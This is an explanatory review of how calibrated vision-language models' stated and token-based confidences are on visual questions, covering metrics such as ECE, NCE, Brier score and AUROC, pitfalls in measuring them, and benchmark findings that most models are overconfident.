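# Calibration and Stated Confidence of Vision-Language Models on Visual Questions

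## What does it mean for a model's confidence about an image to be calibrated?

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and generates text. A user can, for example, give it a photograph, a chart or an X-ray and ask a question about it. The GPT, Claude and Gemini models that people use through chat services are VLMs, as are openly downloadable families such as Qwen-VL, InternVL and LLaVA. Many papers call VLMs multimodal large language models.

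The same model can also give a probability that that answer is right. The model is calibrated if these probabilities match its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are correct. It is overconfident if its confidence is higher than its accuracy, and underconfident if its confidence is lower.

The main practical use of a confidence score is deferral, in which a system acts on the model's answer when confidence is high and hands the case to a person when it is low. For this, confidence should roughly match accuracy on average and be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. A model can have either property without the other, so researchers need more than one measure.

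### From image to answer

Most VLMs have three parts, a design that *Attention-Free and Lightweight Token Reduction for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes as typical. A vision encoder turns the image into a list of vectors, roughly one for each small patch. A connector, usually a neural network of only a couple of layers, converts those vectors into the form in which a language model represents words. The language model then takes the converted patches together with the question and generates the reply. (The connector also goes by projector, merger or adapter.)

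The connector in Alibaba's Qwen3-VL compresses each 2×2 block of encoder vectors into a single visual token, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). A token is the unit a language model works in, normally a word or a piece of one, and an embedding is the vector that stands for a token. The language model then treats the picture as more input. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) describes it as taking the patches "exactly as if they were token embeddings".

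The language model usually exists before the rest. According to *Unveiling Uncertainty* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024), LLaVA's developers trained it in two stages, keeping the encoder frozen in both. They first trained only the connector, then trained the connector and the language model on instructions about images. Qwen3-VL's developers also began by training only the connector, but then unfroze all three parts. In both cases, the language model, which produces the answer and any confidence in it, started out as a text-only model.

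It produces the answer one token at a time. At each step the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token $k$ in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p(k) = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j)}$$

A vision-language model's word probabilities depend on the image, the prompt and every token already written, as *CWCD* (2026), a paper on generating chest X-ray reports, explains. The standard design has no separate measure of how well the model perceived the image, so blur or darkness can lower the confidence only by changing the visual tokens and, through them, the word probabilities.

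### Two places to read a confidence

The first source is the model's token probabilities, which give a token-based confidence. This is easy to obtain for multiple-choice questions, because each option can be labeled with a letter that corresponds to one token. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) did this with text-only models, ending the prompt at "Answer:" and taking the probability the model gave to each letter. The probability of the chosen letter serves as the confidence, either raw or divided by the total for all the offered letters.

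After this division, the top option out of four always has a probability of at least 25%, whereas a confidence number written by the model can be lower. Kadavath and colleagues also point out that the model only has to weigh the options against each other. A high probability for (B) can mean that (B) is right, or just that (A), (C) and (D) look worse.

Free-form answers run over several tokens, and someone has to combine them. Ferdous (2026), in *Bigger or Cheaper?*, a study of small Qwen models on degraded photographs, takes the mean probability over the $T$ tokens of the answer,

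$$c = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x),$$

where $x$ is the image and question and $y_t$ is the $t$-th token written. The average has to stop at the end of the answer. If the model has also written "Confidence: 90", including those digits would mix the stated number into the token-based one, and any comparison between them would be circular. Ferdous isolates the answer by matching character positions back to tokens.

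The mean of an answer's token probabilities is a score between 0 and 1, but it may not match the chance that the answer is right. Suppose a model names a city in three tokens with probabilities 0.60, 0.98 and 0.99. Nearly all the uncertainty is in the first token, because the other two only complete the spelling. The mean is 0.86, but the probability of the whole string is the product of the three, 0.58.

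Neither figure accounts for paraphrase. A model can be confident of a fact but split its probability between different wordings, and Kadavath and colleagues give the example of "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". They expected calibrated probabilities only when the model was shown the answer options.

The second place is the text of the reply, where the model writes a number when an evaluator asks for one. This is stated confidence, which most papers call verbalized confidence. *Overconfidence is Key* (Groot and Valdenegro-Toro, 2024), one of the first studies to try this with images, asked for a confidence rating between 0 and 100% in the format "Answer (confidence%)". *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) had the model reason step by step first and then put its answer and a percentage in separate tags.

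Xuan and colleagues also tested self-reflection and top-K prompting, which are more elaborate procedures. In self-reflection, the model answers in one round and rates that answer in a second. In top-K prompting, it proposes several answers with a confidence for each, and the evaluator keeps the one with the highest confidence.

A large advantage of stated confidence is that it works with any model that returns text, including commercial models whose token probabilities are private. Its weakness is that the model generates a number like "95" as it does any other text, by picking tokens that are likely to come next, so the number need not match the probability of the answer before it.

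Another method combines elements of both. After the model has answered, the evaluator shows it the question and the proposed answer, asks whether the answer is (A) True or (B) False, and takes the probability the model assigns to (A). Kadavath and colleagues call this P(True). Because this token probability applies to a judgement about the answer rather than to its wording, it avoids the paraphrase problem.

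### Twenty questions, four measures

Suppose a VLM answers twenty questions about photographs. It gives 95% confidence on ten of them and 75% on the other ten, and gets 6 right in each group. Its accuracy is 12 out of 20, or 60%, while its mean confidence is 85%.

The formal standard comes from Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, which dealt with classifiers that choose among fixed labels. A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence level $p$,

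$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p.$$

Calibration describes a model over a whole population of questions. One wrong answer at 95% confidence does not show that a model is miscalibrated, since one in twenty such answers should be wrong. A model can also be calibrated on one set of questions but not on another. The exact accuracy at each confidence level cannot be computed from a finite test, so the usual measures approximate it by grouping answers with similar confidence into bins.

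A reliability diagram plots each bin's accuracy on the vertical axis against its confidence on the horizontal axis. If the model is perfectly calibrated, the points fall on the diagonal. The twenty questions give two points, (0.95, 0.60) and (0.75, 0.60), both below the diagonal, which indicates overconfidence. Guo and colleagues warn that the diagram does not show how many answers each bin holds, and a large gap may be based on only three questions, so they print a histogram of the confidences beside it.

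Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. For $M$ bins, where bin $B_m$ holds $|B_m|$ of the $n$ answers,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Here the gaps are 0.35 and 0.15 and each bin holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.25. Some papers also report the maximum calibration error, which is the largest single gap, 0.35 in this example.

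The absolute value in the formula throws away direction. Groot and Valdenegro-Toro therefore proposed net calibration error (NCE), which keeps the sign:

$$\text{NCE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl(\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr).$$

NCE subtracts confidence from accuracy, so a negative value means overconfidence, which many readers will find backwards. The twenty questions have an NCE of −0.25. The paper that introduced NCE gets the sign wrong at one point, describing an NCE of −74.8% as underconfidence. Its formulas for ECE and NCE also divide by the number of bins, but the figures it reports require dividing by the number of answers, as above.

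With the right divisor, the binning doesn't affect NCE, which equals overall accuracy minus mean confidence. This makes NCE robust, but it also lets overconfidence and underconfidence cancel. If the model had got 9 of 10 answers right at 75% confidence and 8 of 10 right at 95%, it would be underconfident by 0.15 in the first group and overconfident by 0.15 in the second, so its NCE would be zero and its ECE 0.15.

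The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between each confidence $c_i$ and the outcome $a_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - a_i)^2.$$

Lower is better, and a model that always gave 50% would score 0.25. The twenty questions score 0.3125, which is worse than that. The figure splits into two parts. The squared calibration gaps, averaged over the two groups, contribute 0.0725. The remaining 0.24 is there because each group mixes 60% right answers with 40% wrong ones, and no single number can fit both. (A model minimises its expected Brier score by reporting its true chance of being right, which has made the score attractive as a training signal.)

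Last comes AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_{+}n_{-}}\sum_{i\,\text{right}}\;\sum_{j\,\text{wrong}}\Bigl(\mathbf{1}[c_i > c_j] + \tfrac12\,\mathbf{1}[c_i = c_j]\Bigr),$$

where $n_{+}$ and $n_{-}$ are the numbers of right and wrong answers. It measures discrimination and ignores calibration altogether. With 12 right answers and 8 wrong there are 96 pairs. In 24 of them the right answer has the higher confidence, in 24 the wrong one does, and 48 are ties, so the AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance. The 95s were no more reliable than the 75s.

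If every confidence is replaced by 60%, the average matches the accuracy exactly, so the ECE falls from 0.25 to 0 and the Brier score falls to 0.24. The AUROC stays at 0.5 because every pair of right and wrong answers is now tied. The scores are calibrated but useless for telling which answers to trust. Scores can also separate right answers from wrong ones without being calibrated, as they would if the model had put 95% on each of its 12 right answers and 90% on each of its 8 wrong ones.

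| Confidence on the twenty answers | ECE | NCE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% on ten (6 right), 75% on ten (6 right) | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.3125 | 0.5 |
| 60% on all twenty (12 right) | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 95% on the 12 right, 90% on the 8 wrong | 0.39 | −0.33 | 0.3255 | 1.0 |

The last row has the worst ECE and Brier score of the three, but a user who had learned to accept only answers with 95% confidence would never act on a wrong one. Relabelling 95% as 100% and 90% as 0% would fix that row completely. No relabelling can fix the middle row, because its scores carry no information about which answers are right. Methods such as temperature scaling, which divides the logits by one fitted number before the softmax, are milder forms of relabelling and have the same limit.

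### Where the measurement goes wrong

ECE depends on how the evaluator draws the bins. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, a study of stated confidence in language models on text questions, recomputed the ECE of a single set of GPT-5.2 answers. Ten bins of equal width gave 0.082, fifteen gave 0.095 and twenty gave 0.102. Ten bins holding equal numbers of answers gave 0.051. That is a twofold range without a change in any answer or any score. (Their text puts the swing between ten and twenty bins at about 13%; the values in their own table make it 24%.)

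This especially affects stated confidence because models tend to give round numbers. In Dai and Wang's data, the three most common values made up between 78% and 92% of each model's replies, so a small shift in a boundary can move many answers into a different bin. Round numbers such as 90% also fall exactly on the boundaries of ten equal bins. Guo and colleagues include the upper edge in each bin, which puts 90% and 95% in different bins. Including the lower edge instead puts them in the same bin, and the ECE in the last row of the table drops from 0.39 to 0.33.

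Estimates of ECE have two opposing biases. One comes from wide bins, which hide error because overconfident and underconfident answers in the same bin cancel out. The model with 9 of 10 answers right at 75% confidence and 8 of 10 right at 95% has an ECE of 0.15 with ten bins but 0 with two. This is why, as *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) notes, a fixed binning scheme gives a lower bound on the true error.

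Small samples, by contrast, inflate the ECE. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) observes that for a model of fixed calibration, the ECE shrinks as the test grows. This is due to chance. A model that is right 60% of the time and always gives 60% confidence will get exactly 6 out of 10 only about a quarter of the time, and any other score counts as calibration error. Its ECE averages 0.12 on ten questions and about 0.01 on a thousand. The zero in the middle row is also partly a small-sample artefact, since the 60% came from the same twenty answers it was scored on. Adding bins increases the noise because each bin holds fewer answers, and *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) presents the choice of how many to use as a trade-off between bias and variance.

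Comparing ECE across papers is therefore risky. Guo and colleagues use bins of equal width and Kadavath and colleagues use bins with equal counts, while Chen and colleagues write "10 equal-sized bins", which could mean either. Even within one study, the ranking of models can depend on the ECE variant. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found this for image classifiers, although its broader conclusions held under all the variants. Differences of a few hundredths deserve little weight unless the binning and the questions are the same.

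AUROC doesn't use bins, but it is undefined when a model gets everything right, because there are no wrong answers to compare with the right ones. With only two or three errors, it can be computed but is unstable. Ferdous marks conditions at or near 100% accuracy as not applicable and leaves them out of the averages.

Calibration scores also depend on how refusals are counted. Groot and Valdenegro-Toro showed GPT-4V, an early OpenAI VLM, a photograph of a large flock and asked how many birds there were. It replied that an exact count was not feasible and gave 0% confidence. They scored this as a wrong answer at 0% confidence, which counts as perfect calibration. Adding five such refusals to the twenty questions improves the ECE from 0.25 to 0.20, the Brier score from 0.3125 to 0.25 and the AUROC from 0.5 to 0.69, although the model is no better at judging the answers it actually gave. For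 their factual questions, Xuan and colleagues instead compute ECE only over those the model attempted. Both rules are defensible, but they measure different things, so results under one do not carry over to the other.

Some replies contain an answer but no usable confidence. Dai and Wang found in pilot runs that about 8% of confidences were ranges or decimals unless the prompt required an integer, and they excluded replies that broke the required format. When Ferdous tested one small model compressed to 4-bit precision, the software could extract a confidence from only 64% of its replies, and many of the rest were a bare label such as "Beignets". Dropping those replies is harmless only if they resemble the ones that remain. If the software had failed on the ten answers at 75%, the remaining ten would show an ECE of 0.35.

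All these measures also depend on marking the answers correctly. This is trivial for option letters, but free text requires rules, and the rules affect the result. Ferdous ignores case and punctuation, accepts an exact match, and otherwise accepts a reply that contains exactly one of the offered options. He also counts bare labels as answers, because requiring the prescribed format would have understated the accuracy of the model that followed it least.

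Open questions without options are even harder to score. For the photograph of the flock, Groot and Valdenegro-Toro's reference answer was "Over 100 birds, hard to count the exact number". Google's Gemini Pro Vision answered 100 at 80% confidence, and they marked it wrong and overconfident. A more lenient marker might have accepted it. On a test of twenty questions, accepting just one of the wrong answers given at 95% confidence lowers the ECE from 0.25 to 0.20.

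## How well do vision-language models' stated confidences match their accuracy?

Vision-language models usually state confidence that is too high, often by 25 percentage points or more. In the main 2025 study, most of them stated an average confidence of around 90% on a difficult exam benchmark, but their accuracy ranged from 39% to 70%. OpenAI's o3 was the clear exception, and the reason is still unknown.

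### Thirty-nine photographs from Japan

The flock of birds comes from Japanese Uncertain Scenes, a set of 39 photographs that Groot and Valdenegro-Toro put together to test stated confidence. They used private photographs so that no model could have trained on them. Three of the photographs have two questions each, which makes 42 questions in all. Most involve counting things, naming a place or identifying an object. A few are trick questions, such as how many pieces of sushi are in a picture of sushi drawings, or whether Tokyo Tower is the Eiffel Tower. For seven of the questions, Groot and Valdenegro-Toro's answer key gives the ideal response as no answer and 0% confidence.

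In December 2023, GPT-4V and Google's Gemini Pro Vision answered each question once. GPT-4V was 51.2% accurate and Gemini 50.0%, but their mean confidences were 62.6% and 88.4%. The ECE was 0.113 for GPT-4V and 0.384 for Gemini. For both models, NCE was the negative of ECE, so neither was underconfident in any bin. In a photograph of five octopuses, GPT-4V counted one and Gemini counted two, both with 100% confidence.

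With only 42 questions, accuracy alone has a margin of error of about 15 points, so Gemini's gap of 38 points is too large to be chance, but GPT-4V's gap of 11 points is weak evidence. GPT-4V's mean confidence is also lower partly because its refusals have 0% confidence.

Groot and Valdenegro-Toro also asked for uncertainty in a form better suited to counting. On six of the questions they requested either a mean and standard deviation or a 95% confidence interval, meaning a range that should contain the true count 95 times out of 100. They published five examples of each:

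| Right answer | GPT-4V, mean ± SD | GPT-4V, 95% interval | Gemini, mean ± SD | Gemini, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–30 | 4.5 ± 2 | 0–2 | 10.5 ± 1.5 | 11–17 |
| 201 | 230 ± 10 | 155–159 | 96.3 ± 1.5 | 155–165 |
| 5 | 1 ± 0 | 1–1 | 1 ± 0 | 1–1 |
| 30–35 | 36 ± 5 | 99–121 | 56 ± 5 | 37–47 |
| 23 | 24 ± 3 | 12–22 | 15 ± 2 | 15–19 |

None of the ten intervals contains the right answer, though nine or ten of them should. GPT-4V's answers also differ between the two formats. For the photograph of 23 lanterns, it gave a mean of 24 with a standard deviation of 3, which implies a 95% range of about 18 to 30. That range contains the answer, but the interval it gave directly stops at 22. For the picture with 30 to 35 objects, its estimate was 36 in one format and around 110 in the other. The authors call this part a proof of concept and leave it out of their conclusions, which seems right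 because it has only six questions.

### Ten models on five benchmarks

Xuan and colleagues ran a much larger test in 2025, with established benchmarks and models from several companies. They sorted the models into three groups:

- Instruction-tuned models, which developers train to follow requests and which don't specialise in long reasoning. This group includes GPT-4.1, Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 and Kimi-VL-A3B-Instruct.
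- Text reasoning models, which write out a long reasoning trace in words before answering. These are OpenAI's o1, Skywork-R1V2 and Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking.
- Visual reasoning models, which can also work with the image during their reasoning, for instance by zooming in on a detail. OpenAI calls this "thinking with images", and the group consists of its o3 and o4-mini.

The five benchmarks cover different kinds of questions. MMMU-Pro has exam-style questions from many disciplines, with up to ten options each in this study. VideoMMMU tests what a model learns from instructional videos, and the researchers gave each model 32 evenly spaced frames per video. Visual SimpleQA has questions about pictures with short factual answers. MathVista and MathVision contain math problems with diagrams.

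All the models got essentially the same step-by-step prompt, which included a sample reply with a confidence of 80%. The sample may have pulled some stated confidences toward 80%, though the results suggest the effect was weak. Xuan and colleagues computed ECE with ten bins.

Each cell below gives accuracy in percent, then ECE. The last column, explained after the table, is not from the paper.

| Model | Group | MMMU-Pro | Visual SimpleQA | MathVista | MathVision | Mean confidence on MMMU-Pro, at most |
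|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | visual reasoning | 73.7 / 0.047 | 73.6 / 0.085 | 50.0 / 0.242 | 56.0 / 0.111 | 78.4% |
| o4-mini | visual reasoning | 68.7 / 0.174 | 66.5 / 0.069 | 48.5 / 0.388 | 52.4 / 0.327 | 86.1% |
| o1 | text reasoning | 70.4 / 0.245 | 70.6 / 0.145 | 46.7 / 0.474 | 51.0 / 0.447 | 94.9% |
| Skywork-R1V2 38B | text reasoning | 55.2 / 0.312 | 45.5 / 0.365 | 44.7 / 0.438 | 39.6 / 0.427 | 86.4% |
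| Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking | text reasoning | 45.2 / 0.433 | 39.3 / 0.476 | 46.7 / 0.475 | 30.5 / 0.598 | 88.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | instruction-tuned | 65.0 / 0.321 | 67.1 / 0.275 | 47.9 / 0.485 | 43.0 / 0.535 | 97.1% |
| InternVL3 78B | instruction-tuned | 55.1 / 0.387 | 44.0 / 0.402 | 47.1 / 0.480 | 34.2 / 0.617 | 93.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | instruction-tuned | 53.8 / 0.392 | 49.6 / 0.371 | 49.9 / 0.466 | 40.8 / 0.580 | 93.0% |
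| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | instruction-tuned | 38.7 / 0.496 | 32.2 / 0.252 | 45.5 / 0.418 | 24.9 / 0.660 | 88.3% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B-Instruct | instruction-tuned | 38.7 / 0.492 | 35.3 / 0.421 | 42.6 / 0.482 | 28.3 / 0.612 | 87.9% |

VideoMMMU has separate scores for perception, comprehension and adaptation (applying what the video taught to a new problem), which brings the total to seven scores per model. The eight models outside the visual reasoning group have an expected calibration error (ECE) above 0.25 on 47 of their 56 scores.

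The reliability diagrams for MathVision show that most of the models were overconfident over a wide range of bins. It is also possible to work out roughly how confident they were. ECE can never be smaller than the gap between mean confidence and accuracy, so

$$\text{mean confidence} \le \text{accuracy} + \text{ECE},$$

and the two sides are equal if the model is not underconfident in any bin. This is how the last column comes about. For a model that is overconfident nearly everywhere, the bound should be close to the real figure. (It cannot be applied to Visual SimpleQA, where the ECE leaves out questions that the model did not attempt.)

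Excluding o3, the bounds for the other nine models lie between 86% and 97%, while their accuracies range from 38.7% to 70.4%. These models have similar stated confidence and differ mainly in accuracy. GPT-4.1's ECE on MMMU-Pro is 0.321, close to the 0.35 it would have if it gave 100% confidence on every answer, since its ECE would then equal one minus its accuracy.

The ECE ranking mostly reflects accuracy. Across the ten models, the rank correlation between accuracy and ECE on MMMU-Pro is −0.97, where −1 would mean that the two orders are exact opposites. Groot and Valdenegro-Toro had already asked whether GPT-4, the best calibrated model on their text tasks, was well calibrated only because it got more answers right.

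A lower ECE can come from higher accuracy rather than lower confidence, as it does for Qwen2.5-VL on MMMU-Pro. The 72B model has an ECE of 0.392 there, against 0.496 for the 7B model, only because it is 15 points more accurate. Its confidence bound is about five points higher. On MathVista, where the 72B model is only four points more accurate, its ECE is worse, at 0.466 against 0.418. The larger model is more accurate and seems to be more confident as well.

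MathVista is the best benchmark for comparing the models' calibration because their accuracy hardly varies, from 42.6% to 50.0%. On MathVision it ranges from 24.9% to 56.0%, although Xuan and colleagues claim that the models have similar accuracy on both benchmarks. On MathVista, o3 is clearly the best calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.242, but it is still far from calibrated. o4-mini, at 0.388, is only slightly better than Qwen2.5-VL 7B, at 0.418, and the other models have ECEs of up to 0.485.

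o3's stated confidence varies with its accuracy, at least between sets of questions. It could have got its low ECE on MMMU-Pro by stating about 74%, its accuracy there, on every answer. But a constant 74% would give an ECE of about 0.32 on the adaptation questions of VideoMMMU, where its accuracy is 41.7%, and its actual ECE there is 0.092. The main results don't include AUROC, which would measure how well o3's confidence separates right from wrong answers within a set.

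### Does thinking with images improve calibration?

Xuan and colleagues conclude that visual reasoning models are consistently better calibrated, and they suggest that reasoning in the image itself is critical for reliable confidence. Their data support the first claim, since o3 and o4-mini both have a lower ECE than each of the other eight models on all seven scores.

The evidence that working with the image explains the better results is much weaker. The visual reasoning group consists of two closed OpenAI models, which differ from the rest in training data, size, training method and probably much else. Isolating the effect of working with the image would require comparing the same model with and without that ability. Xuan and colleagues couldn't do this, and they list it as a limitation. They add that OpenAI has not published enough detail for anyone to analyse why the two models do better,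 and that they couldn't check whether the pattern holds in other model families.

Their results also contain some evidence against thinking with images as the main cause. If it were, o3 and o4-mini should be similarly calibrated, but on MMMU-Pro they differ in ECE by 0.127. That is more than the 0.071 difference between o4-mini and o1, which reasons only in text.

The bounds on mean confidence suggest the same thing. For o4-mini and Skywork-R1V2, an open text reasoning model, they are 86.1% and 86.4% on MMMU-Pro, 87.3% and 88.5% on MathVista, and 85.1% and 82.3% on MathVision. If the bounds are close to the true means, o4-mini was about as confident as Skywork-R1V2 and had a lower ECE because it was right more often. Only o3 stated much lower confidence than the others, so the claim about a group of models may apply only to o3.

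Another clue comes from the paper's comparison of the same problems given as pictures or as text. When the problem was a chess game written as a list of moves, o3 had no image to think with but still had an ECE of 0.106, against 0.460 for GPT-4.1.

Reasoning in general might still help, whether or not it involves the image. o1 has a lower ECE than GPT-4.1 on all seven scores, but the two models also differ in training. The Instruct and Thinking versions of Kimi-VL-A3B are closer to a controlled comparison, and Thinking has the lower ECE on five of the seven scores. On MMMU-Pro, its ECE is 0.059 lower and its accuracy is 6.5 points higher, so the gain in accuracy accounts for all of the improvement. Thinking has the higher ECE on Visual SimpleQA and on the perception questions of VideoMMMU. On the perception questions, its ECE is 0.343, against 0.203 for Instruct, and its accuracy is ten points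 lower.

Later work has confirmed that o3 is unusual but has done less to explain it. *VMMU* (2025), a benchmark of Vietnamese exam-style questions with images, asked models for their own confidence and found the following:

| Model | Mean stated confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 96.8% | 0.482 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93.2% | 0.338 |
| o3 | 56.7% | 0.177 |

GPT-4.1's mean confidence is almost the same as the 97.1% bound from Xuan and colleagues' MMMU-Pro figures, which suggests that the bound is a good guide for that model. On this test, o3 was underconfident on average, by between 3 and 18 points. It had the highest accuracy, and Gemini's confidence and ECE imply that Gemini's accuracy was at least 59.5%, so o3's accuracy was above its mean confidence of 56.7%.

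*VMMU* attributes the difference to thinking, which it says makes models more conservative and better calibrated. But o3 is the only model in the comparison that it classes as a thinking model, so the comparison replicates the o3 result in another language without separating the effect of reasoning from o3's other characteristics.

There is also evidence that more reasoning can worsen calibration. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) varied how many tokens Gemini 2.5 Flash could spend on reasoning before it answered. The model had to judge how much confidence experts had placed in written statements, some from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). On the IPCC statements, it overstated the experts' confidence by 6 points with no reasoning and by 21.3 points with 384 tokens of reasoning. On a second set of statements, the overstatement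 rose from 15.6 to 35.6 points at 320 tokens.

That experiment used only text and measured the model against experts' confidence instead of its own accuracy, so it doesn't directly contradict the results on images. It does rule out the simple view that a model gets better at judging uncertainty the longer it reasons.

Two studies raise doubts about the proposed mechanism. Thinking with images can improve confidence only if the model uses what it sees when it manipulates the image and its stated confidence depends on its reasoning. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (2026) tested the first condition in six models on five benchmarks by intervening on their reasoning. Some models called image tools without using the returned images. Others used them but planned their tool calls poorly, and a minority of cases produced most of the gain in accuracy. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026)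 found that stated confidence in Qwen3-VL-8B is largely independent of the reasoning trace. Neither result is about o3, which may well work differently.

The evidence supports only the claim that o3 states lower and better calibrated confidence than other models of its time. This may be because o3 thinks with images, or because OpenAI trained it in some way that discouraged high confidence. Outsiders cannot tell these explanations apart.

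### Newer models in a matching game

GPT-4.1 and o3 date from 2025. Wang and Rambow (2026), in *When Seeing Is Not Enough*, tested newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and open models such as Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-VL. The task is a game psychologists have long used to study how people refer to things. One player, the director, describes a picture, and the other, the matcher, has to find it in a grid of 12 to 18 similar ones. The grids show dogs, two collections of baskets, or tangrams, which are abstract figures made of simple shapes.

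The VLM under test is always the matcher, and it gives a confidence from 0 to 100 with each selection. The director is a fixed model, GPT-5.4, working from descriptions that came out of successful games between people. The researchers varied how much the matcher learns at the start:

- In the Static condition, it gets a full description and must choose without asking anything.
- In the Full condition, it gets the same description and may ask follow-up questions.
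- In the Partial condition, it starts with only one uninformative attribute and can ask for the rest.
- In the None condition, it starts with nothing and has to find the target through yes/no questions.

Accuracy varied a lot between models and conditions. Some of the results, in percent:

| Model | Static | Full | Partial | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.5 | 89.9 | 89.0 | 56.7 |
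| GPT-5.5 | 65.8 | 69.5 | 71.4 | 59.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 66.1 | 69.4 | 65.5 | 43.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 67.8 | 65.3 | 54.5 | 37.9 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 48.8 | 50.5 | 44.0 | 23.9 |

The matcher's confidence tended to fall as it had to find out more for itself, but not enough to match its accuracy. In the reliability diagrams, which cover 2,144 selections from each of eight models, most points lie below the diagonal, which indicates overconfidence. The overconfidence is worst in the Partial and None conditions, where a matcher has to recognise that it doesn't yet have enough information to choose. The models were poor at this, and they remained overconfident when Wang and Rambow replaced the human descriptions with ones written by GPT-5.4, which were easier for most models to use.

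Wang and Rambow rely on diagrams because ECE added little to accuracy, with which it had a rank correlation of −0.96. They explain that less accurate models have larger gaps between confidence and accuracy even when their patterns of confidence look much the same. Xuan and colleagues' MMMU-Pro results show nearly the same correlation, −0.97. This agreement between two very different tests of two generations of models is a good reason to distrust any claim that one VLM is better calibrated than another if it rests on ECE alone and the models differ in accuracy.

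They also tested the effect of reasoning more directly than the earlier studies, by having GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-Mini play the tangram game with no reasoning, medium effort and high effort, changing nothing else. More effort moved the points somewhat closer to the diagonal, and nearly all of the gain came between none and medium. Accuracy also increased, at least when the matcher could ask questions. In the Full condition, GPT-5.4 went from 52.4% without reasoning to 60.7% at medium effort and 61.3% at high effort. Some of the improvement in calibration may therefore come from better answers, as with the Kimi models. This is the cleanest comparison available, and it shows a small benefit, much smaller than the difference between o3 and GPT-4.1.

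The matcher could revise an earlier choice in light of later information, and ideally its confidence would then follow the evidence. Revisions were rare, and 26 of the 49 corrected a mistake. Gemini 3.1 Pro made 17 revisions, 13 of them corrections, yet its confidence fell by 4.3 points on average. GPT-5.4 made six revisions, none of which corrected a mistake and three of which replaced a right choice with a wrong one. Its confidence still rose by 11.2 points on average. Six cases are too few to support a general conclusion about GPT-5.4, but its confidence was a poor warning sign in these.

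The game is narrower than the questions people usually ask about images. The matcher chooses among similar pictures in a grid, with no cluttered scenes, charts or documents, and the director is also a model. Overconfidence in the None condition might reflect a model's ability to ask good questions more than its vision. The Static condition is closest to ordinary visual question answering, and overconfidence was milder there.

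*Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) compared several ways of estimating confidence on MMMU-Pro, including stated confidence and self-consistency, which samples ten answers and checks how often they agree. Stated confidence was competitive with the other methods only for the strongest model. In medicine, *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) found that every open model it tested was overconfident and that larger models were no better.

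Xuan and colleagues found most models worse calibrated on a picture than on the same problem in text, so calibration on text is a poor guide to calibration on images. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 underconfident on all four types of question in a test of 200 text-only multiple-choice questions. Neither Xuan and colleagues' main results nor Wang and Rambow's eight models include a Claude model, so they don't show whether this underconfidence carries over to images.

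## Does instruction tuning make vision-language models overconfident?

Instruction tuning probably makes VLMs overconfident, but there is little evidence from images. It usually makes text-only models overconfident, though not on every task. The most detailed before-and-after comparison of VLMs found no consistent change in ECE, but its figures show confidence rising much more than accuracy, so models that were underconfident before tuning were mostly overconfident after it. Those models date from 2023, and there appears to be no similar comparison of newer ones.

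### The claim about text-only models

A base model is a language model that has only learned to continue text, through pretraining. Instruction tuning turns it into an assistant. Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that large base models are fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 lost much of its calibration in the training after pretraining.

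*Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting* (He, Cui and colleagues, 2023) compared the Llama models with two tuned families built on them, Vicuna and Llama-2-Chat. Averaged over seven tasks, every tuned model had a higher ECE than its base model. Putting five solved examples in the prompt greatly improved the calibration of the base models but had little effect on the tuned ones.

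The pattern persists in newer models. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared six base models with their tuned versions on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. They also ran the tuned models with the chat template, which marks the user and assistant turns in a conversation.

| Model | Accuracy, base → tuned | ECE, base → tuned | ECE, tuned with chat template |
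|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% → 68.8% | 0.066 → 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% → 78.6% | 0.057 → 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% → 69.8% | 0.043 → 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% → 82.1% | 0.040 → 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% → 57.0% | 0.062 → 0.384 | 0.421 |
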